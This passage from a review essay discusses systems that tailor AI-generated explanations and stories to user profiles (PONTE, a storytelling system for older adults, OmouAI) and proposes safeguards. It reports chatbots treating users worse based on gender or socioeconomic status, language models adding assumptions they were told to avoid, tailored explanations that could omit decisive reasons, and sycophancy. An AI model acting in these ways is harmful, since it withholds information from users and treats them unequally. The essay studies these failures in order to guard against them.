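and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose an applicant's profile starts with a technicality of 0.2 and she would prefer 0.8. If she asks for exact figures as firmly as possible, the value rises to 0.4, so she needs at least three rounds to get what she wants.

Before the user sees an explanation, PONTE checks that the explanation's figures match the original output, that it mentions every required factor, and that its style fits the profile. If a draft fails, PONTE sends the language model a description of the errors, and the model writes another draft. Vineis and colleagues compared this process with a single attempt by the same language model, using data on diabetes and loans.

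| Data and language model | Complete, one attempt | Complete, PONTE | Right style, one attempt | Right style, PONTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, Kimi-k2.5 | 80% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Diabetes, GPT-OSS | 95% | 97% | 39% | 94% |
| Loans, Kimi-k2.5 | 88% | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Loans, GPT-OSS | 91% | 98% | 86% | 99% |

PONTE rejects drafts that fail these same checks, so it was bound to do better on them. Still, the language models could usually repair a faulty draft, in fewer than two steps on average. Three people then gave PONTE feedback while playing assigned roles, and it usually reached the target profile in two or three rounds. Another 17 people, also playing roles, judged the style of finished explanations. Their ratings matched the intended technicality well (0.86 out of 1) and the intended depth less well (0.69). None of these tests measured whether anyone understood the decision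 better.

The four numbers also describe how a person likes to read, not what she believes. An applicant who thinks the bank overlooked her rent could ask for a shorter, plainer and more practical explanation, and PONTE could give her one without mentioning the rent.

*Argumentation-Based Person-Tailored Storytelling for Older Adults* (Baskar, Kaelin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records more about the person. The system writes short stories to encourage older people in healthy activities. Its user model contains the activities someone has logged, her reasons for them, and how important and enjoyable she finds each one. The designers chose a pattern of argument for each purpose a story might have. To persuade someone, for example, the system uses an argument based on her values: she values her independence, walking helps her stay independent, so she should keep walking.

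Fifty-five people aged 66 to 83 tried the stories. Each picked whichever of five fictional people was most like them and read stories about that person, instead of entering their own activities. They recognised the intended purpose of a story only 30.6% of the time and gave the stories an average of 2.62 out of 5 for relevance. Thirty of the 55 said they would not use such a system. Stories based on the participants' own lives might have done better, since five characters cannot represent 55 people closely.

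The researchers also checked whether sentences about the fictional person agreed with her profile. The profile supported 23 of 34 such sentences from the full system, and 22 of 38 when they removed the argument patterns, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the unsupported sentences were plausible additions. In an earlier trial, health professionals had noticed that the system inferred a competitive personality from an interest in watching sport. The language model added assumptions even though it had a written profile and instructions to keep to it. The argument patterns did raise the number of stated reasons per story from 1.2 to 6.1, which gives readers more to examine and dispute.

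*OMOUAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) presents OmouAI, a system for debating public policy that models people other than the user. The user enters a proposal and chooses simulated personas to discuss it with. Each persona has three to five values, a list of the kinds of evidence it accepts, and a level of caution. A persona may represent an affected group, an expert or a devil's advocate who only attacks. A language model writes the personas' arguments and gives them base scores, and the system calculates the verdict from the resulting graph.

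In OmouAI, the user states her own views instead of leaving the system to infer them. When she types an argument, the system suggests where it belongs in the graph, which she confirms or corrects. The argument's base score depends on her confidence in it, which she rates on a five-level scale. The designers hope OmouAI's personas will reduce sycophancy, and a devil's advocate at least cannot simply agree with her. But the user could choose only personas who share her opinions, and a persona labelled "tenant" may leave out what real tenants would say.

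| System | Fixed in advance | What the user can change | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PONTE | Four dimensions of style and the starting profiles | Her position on each dimension | 3 and 17 people playing roles |
| Storytelling system | The kinds of facts it records and an argument pattern for each purpose | Her activities and reasons | 55 older adults, reading about fictional people |
| OmouAI | The form of a persona and the rules for scoring arguments | The personas, the arguments and the links between them | No user test reported |

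### Protecting the listener

One safeguard is to show people their profile and let them correct it. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study wanted to see the user model (6.11 out of 7 on average) and to control it (6.00). Seven of the 19 worried about privacy and five found the display uncomfortable, but the display also helped people discover bias. When one man who had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days.

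Correcting the profile does not always solve the problem, because a chatbot can misuse accurate information. One woman's profile listed her gender correctly, but she got better answers only after changing it to male. An applicant should not have to enter false information to get a full explanation.

The most useful profile for explanations would list what the system assumes the person knows and believes about the decision. Mirsky and colleagues recommend explicit user models that record each entry's evidence, uncertainty and past changes. An applicant could then see that the bank's system assumes she knows about the income limit because she once opened a page that mentioned it. Deleting that entry would be much easier for her than guessing why her explanation was incomplete.

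A second safeguard is the default explanation discussed earlier, in which every applicant gets the same core content and the system tailors only the order, wording and examples. The system could then no longer withhold a reason because the applicant seemed uneducated. Telling a language model to ignore personal characteristics is probably not enough, since Neplenbroek and colleagues found that such an instruction worked only for political questions. It would be safer to produce the core content before the language model has access to the conversation or the applicant's profile.

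Finally, the system can compare each tailored version with the original explanation, as PONTE does. PONTE checks figures strictly, but a draft could pass that check by giving the correct figure for an applicant's missed payments and still call them a minor detail when they decided the case. Checking the meaning of the words is harder to automate. Baskar and colleagues tested a possible aid, a language model that labels each part of a story as a claim, a reason or neither. It was right 70% of the time for stories with argument patterns and 45% for those without, so they recommend using it only to assist human reviewers.

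This comparison also relies on the original explanation being correct. Vineis and colleagues assume that the explanation tools behind PONTE are reliable, and if a tool gives the wrong reason for a refusal, every tailored version will repeat it. A bank could also generate explanations of one refusal for applicants with very different profiles, and ask a group of readers to predict the bank's next decisions from each version. If readers of the version for less educated applicants predicted less accurately, the tailoring would have removed information they needed.
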